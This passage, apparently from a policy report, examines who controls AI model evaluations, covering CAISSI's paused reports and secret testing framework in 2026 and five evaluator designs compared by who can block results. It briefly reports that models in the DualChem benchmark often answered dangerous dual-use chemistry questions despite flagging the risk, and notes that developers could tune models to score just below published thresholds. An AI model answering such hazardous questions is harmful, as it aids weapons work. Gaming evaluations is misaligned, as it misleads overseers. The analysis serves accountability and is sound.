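Control over methods matters because a local institute that has it could correct scoring errors sooner, although its involvement does not prevent them. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. This division of authority may not explain the errors, since disagreement in the February exercise was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, even though Japan had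 helped to lead that exercise.

The study's main limitation is its reliance on documents. Reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute did nothing. The twelve projects are the ones that left good public records, so they may not be typical. Two of the joint exercises are also among the twelve, so the two sets of evidence overlap. Three researchers coded the African cases separately, then settled their differences by discussion, but they don't report how often they initially agreed. Adan and colleagues plan interviews, which could establish whether Kenya asked to run models and what answer it got.

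Whatever the answer, they advise organisers of joint exercises to let each participant lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring, and to give each one direct access to the models. They also advise letting participants publish separately and keep using the datasets they helped to build. Organisers could adopt most of these measures by writing them into the terms of the next exercise.

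### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

PAAI is mainly about evaluators who depend on companies or on richer institutes. A government laboratory depends on the government, which may control everything from its targets to whether it survives. The clearest recent example of this dependence is the American testing centre, CAISSI, though much of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials.

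The centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre would continue testing models internally. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order assigned work the centre already did to a new group.

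The government also kept the rules of its new testing scheme secret. It finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it says it sued Cairncross's office and three other bodies on 1 September, and also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme.

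On 30 October, Cairncross's office refused to release any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the office had found 30, totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and reports that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

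According to Bot Mutiny, the office withheld the framework under exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Act. These cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged government communications. Exemption 5's protection for internal deliberation does not normally extend to a policy an agency has adopted, but the exemption also covers legal advice and some presidential communications. If the case continues, a judge can decide whether the exemptions cover all seven pages.

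Chris Fall, the centre's second director of the year, resigned (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, is the acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report of 12 October that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. The ABC News account that the centre reported informally to a White House office followed in November.

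If these accounts are right, Cairncross helped stop the centre's reports, runs the office that is withholding the framework, and has gained influence over the centre's staff. None of this required a change in the law. An informal reporting line is also harder for Congress to examine than a formal one, because there is no public document setting out who can give which orders.

### The arguments for and against

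Security is a serious reason for secrecy. A public report that a model can break into hospital networks helps criminals choose a model. If the government published its threshold for a dangerous model, a developer could train a model to score just below it. Reports may also reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. The White House has defended secrecy for some aspects of the evaluation, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

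This argument applies much better to test questions and unfixed flaws than to the terms of the scheme. A hacker would gain little from learning how long a review lasts or which law authorises it. The list of "trusted partners" that receive models early is a harder case. Publishing it would let outsiders check for favouritism, but it would help thieves choose which companies to target.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supports the administration's security aims but asks it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd points out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek models warned businesses about security weaknesses. The security case for withholding such reports is weak, since anyone can download these models and look for the weaknesses. UK AISI has gone further and published how often GPT-6.2 Astra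 broke into the institute's hardest test network and what each attempt cost. An institute can therefore report a dangerous ability without publishing instructions for using it, although criminals can still learn from the report that the ability exists.

Some people welcome the centre's closeness to the White House because they think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. A White House official said that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to decisions on AI. This is plausible, because test results are of little use if the people deciding whether to act never see them. Britain's institute has direct contact with the prime minister's office, has a much larger budget, and regularly publishes reports. But British ministers may have given it the access and the money because they already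 cared about its work, so copying the reporting line might not bring the budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget the size of Britain's might not give the American centre enough authority, because the law does not set out its responsibilities.

The critics in the ABC News report fear that the White House will politicise decisions about issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings will be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. No altered findings have come to light, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot detect changes if the centre publishes nothing.

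Political control of evaluators could also harm developers. Gizmodo reports that the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In such a dispute, a government could cite an unfavourable secret test, and the developer would struggle to rebut it in public. This gives companies a reason to want evaluators whom the president cannot direct.

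### Who can stop an unwelcome result?

The table compares five ways of organising public evaluation by who can prevent a test and who can block or edit its result.

| Design | Who can prevent the test | Who can stop or edit the result |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The developer, if the model is closed and unreleased | The government |
| Firm working with the government | The developer, since testing is voluntary | The developer, by not sharing its score; the firm, for its own research |
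| Federally funded research centre | The developer, since the federal scheme is voluntary | The department that sponsors the centre, and the agencies that classify the work |
| Clearinghouse that assigns auditors | The developer, by not joining | The clearinghouse, unless auditors have a legal right to publish |
| Evaluators embedded in a company | The developer, by refusing or narrowing the agreement | Nobody outright under the announced terms, but the developer can remove passages |

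A government laboratory can use classified information, employ staff with security clearance and work without payment from the companies it tests. Its main weakness, as CAISI shows, is that officials can stop it from publishing without closing it. Establishing CAISI by statute would help it last, but Congress would have to add a separate duty to publish.

The government can instead work with a private firm. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced a partnership with the centre in February 2025. The two would create tests together, and developers of any size could use them to test their models through Scale and "choose whether to share the results" with the government. Scale argues that this saves governments the time and expense of building their own testing infrastructure.

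The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The government chose the subject, and Scale keeps the questions secret.

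Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. This is useful evidence about safeguards, and Scale released it while the centre's own reports were on hold. A partner can sometimes publish when a government laboratory cannot, at least if the government doesn't object.

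Scale's commercial interests are a weakness of this design. It sells services to developers, and in 2025 Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in the company. Scale also hopes to build similar tests in other fields, which gives it a reason to please the government. Voluntary sharing is a further problem because developers may pass on only their good scores. The government would then see a flattering sample, much as readers of medical journals saw mostly the successful antidepressant trials. Scale could reduce this problem by telling the government which models had taken each test, even when a developer withheld the score.

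Federally funded research centres would avoid these commercial ties but would answer to the Defense Department, which sponsors them. In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests using such centres under Executive Order 14409, including those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Liu bases the approach on FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a product and a federal agency decides whether to authorise it. Liu's version would be more independent of developers, because FedRAMP assessors are normally hired by the cloud company.

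If the department suppressed an unwelcome result, the centre's staff could not legally publish classified findings. The design is therefore better for checking secret tests than for informing the public. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would help outsiders even if every test result stayed secret.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, also writing for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a federal clearinghouse to separate auditors from the companies that pay them. It would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer. If one of ten accredited auditors is lenient, a developer that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient one every time, but under random assignment it would get that auditor in only one of ten audits on average. The other nine would also have less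 reason to become lenient, since leniency would not win them more work.

An opt-in fee weakens this protection. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and one that has received a bad report can leave and stop paying. If one developer supplied 40 per cent of the fund, the clearinghouse would have a strong reason to keep it happy. The compulsory levy that Kalkar and colleagues favour would remove the threat of withdrawal.

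Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent. In response, they propose that private firms do the testing under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and an administration that controlled it could withdraw accreditation from a critical auditor or steer sensitive audits towards a friendly one. The Securities and Exchange Commission has already shown how quickly a supervisor can replace the members of the audit oversight board. A public lottery would make the assignments harder to manipulate, but accreditation would need its own protection, such as published reasons for every withdrawal and a right of appeal to a court.

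Embedded evaluators get closest to the systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. It compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. A month later, OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

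On paper, these terms protect publication better than CAISSI's position does, since no company official can order the evaluators to stop reporting. People inside a company may also notice problems that a month of outside testing would miss. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. The law gives bank examiners access, so a bank cannot dismiss them, while Anthropic and OpenAI granted evaluators access by agreement. An evaluator that hopes to renew the agreement may soften a report before anyone asks for a redaction.

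Removing even one example from a report can hide the main evidence for a criticism, though some redactions, such as the name of an unreleased product, may not matter to readers. Each report could state how many passages the company removed and why, and whether the evaluator thinks the removals change the conclusion. Publication delays need a fixed limit. If a company releases a new model every three months, a three-month delay could mean that a warning appears after most customers have switched to a newer one.

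### Removing the single veto

In all five designs, a developer can prevent at least some tests by withholding access, and only a legal duty would remove that power. Control over publishing the results is easier to divide. A government could pay a laboratory to test a model and also fund an outside group whose grant contract guarantees its right to publish. Suppose both find the same unwelcome result, and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing to release it. If the failures were unrelated, there would be only a 9 per cent chance that neither released it. The benefit would be smaller if both depended on the same developer for access, or if the government and the developer both wanted the result kept quiet.

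A public register of tests would help outsiders notice missing results. Before each test, the evaluator would record the date, the subject and the developer, then add the outcome by a fixed deadline. For an unreleased model, the entry could stay sealed until release. The register would not force anyone to publish, but if it listed 40 tests and only 25 reports had appeared, Congress and journalists would know to ask about the other 15.

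Some of those 15 might have to stay secret for good security reasons, but the official who withheld them should not be the only judge of that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, works for Congress, not the president. A law could give its cleared staff access to the withheld results and require them to report publicly how many there were and whether the stated reasons were justified.
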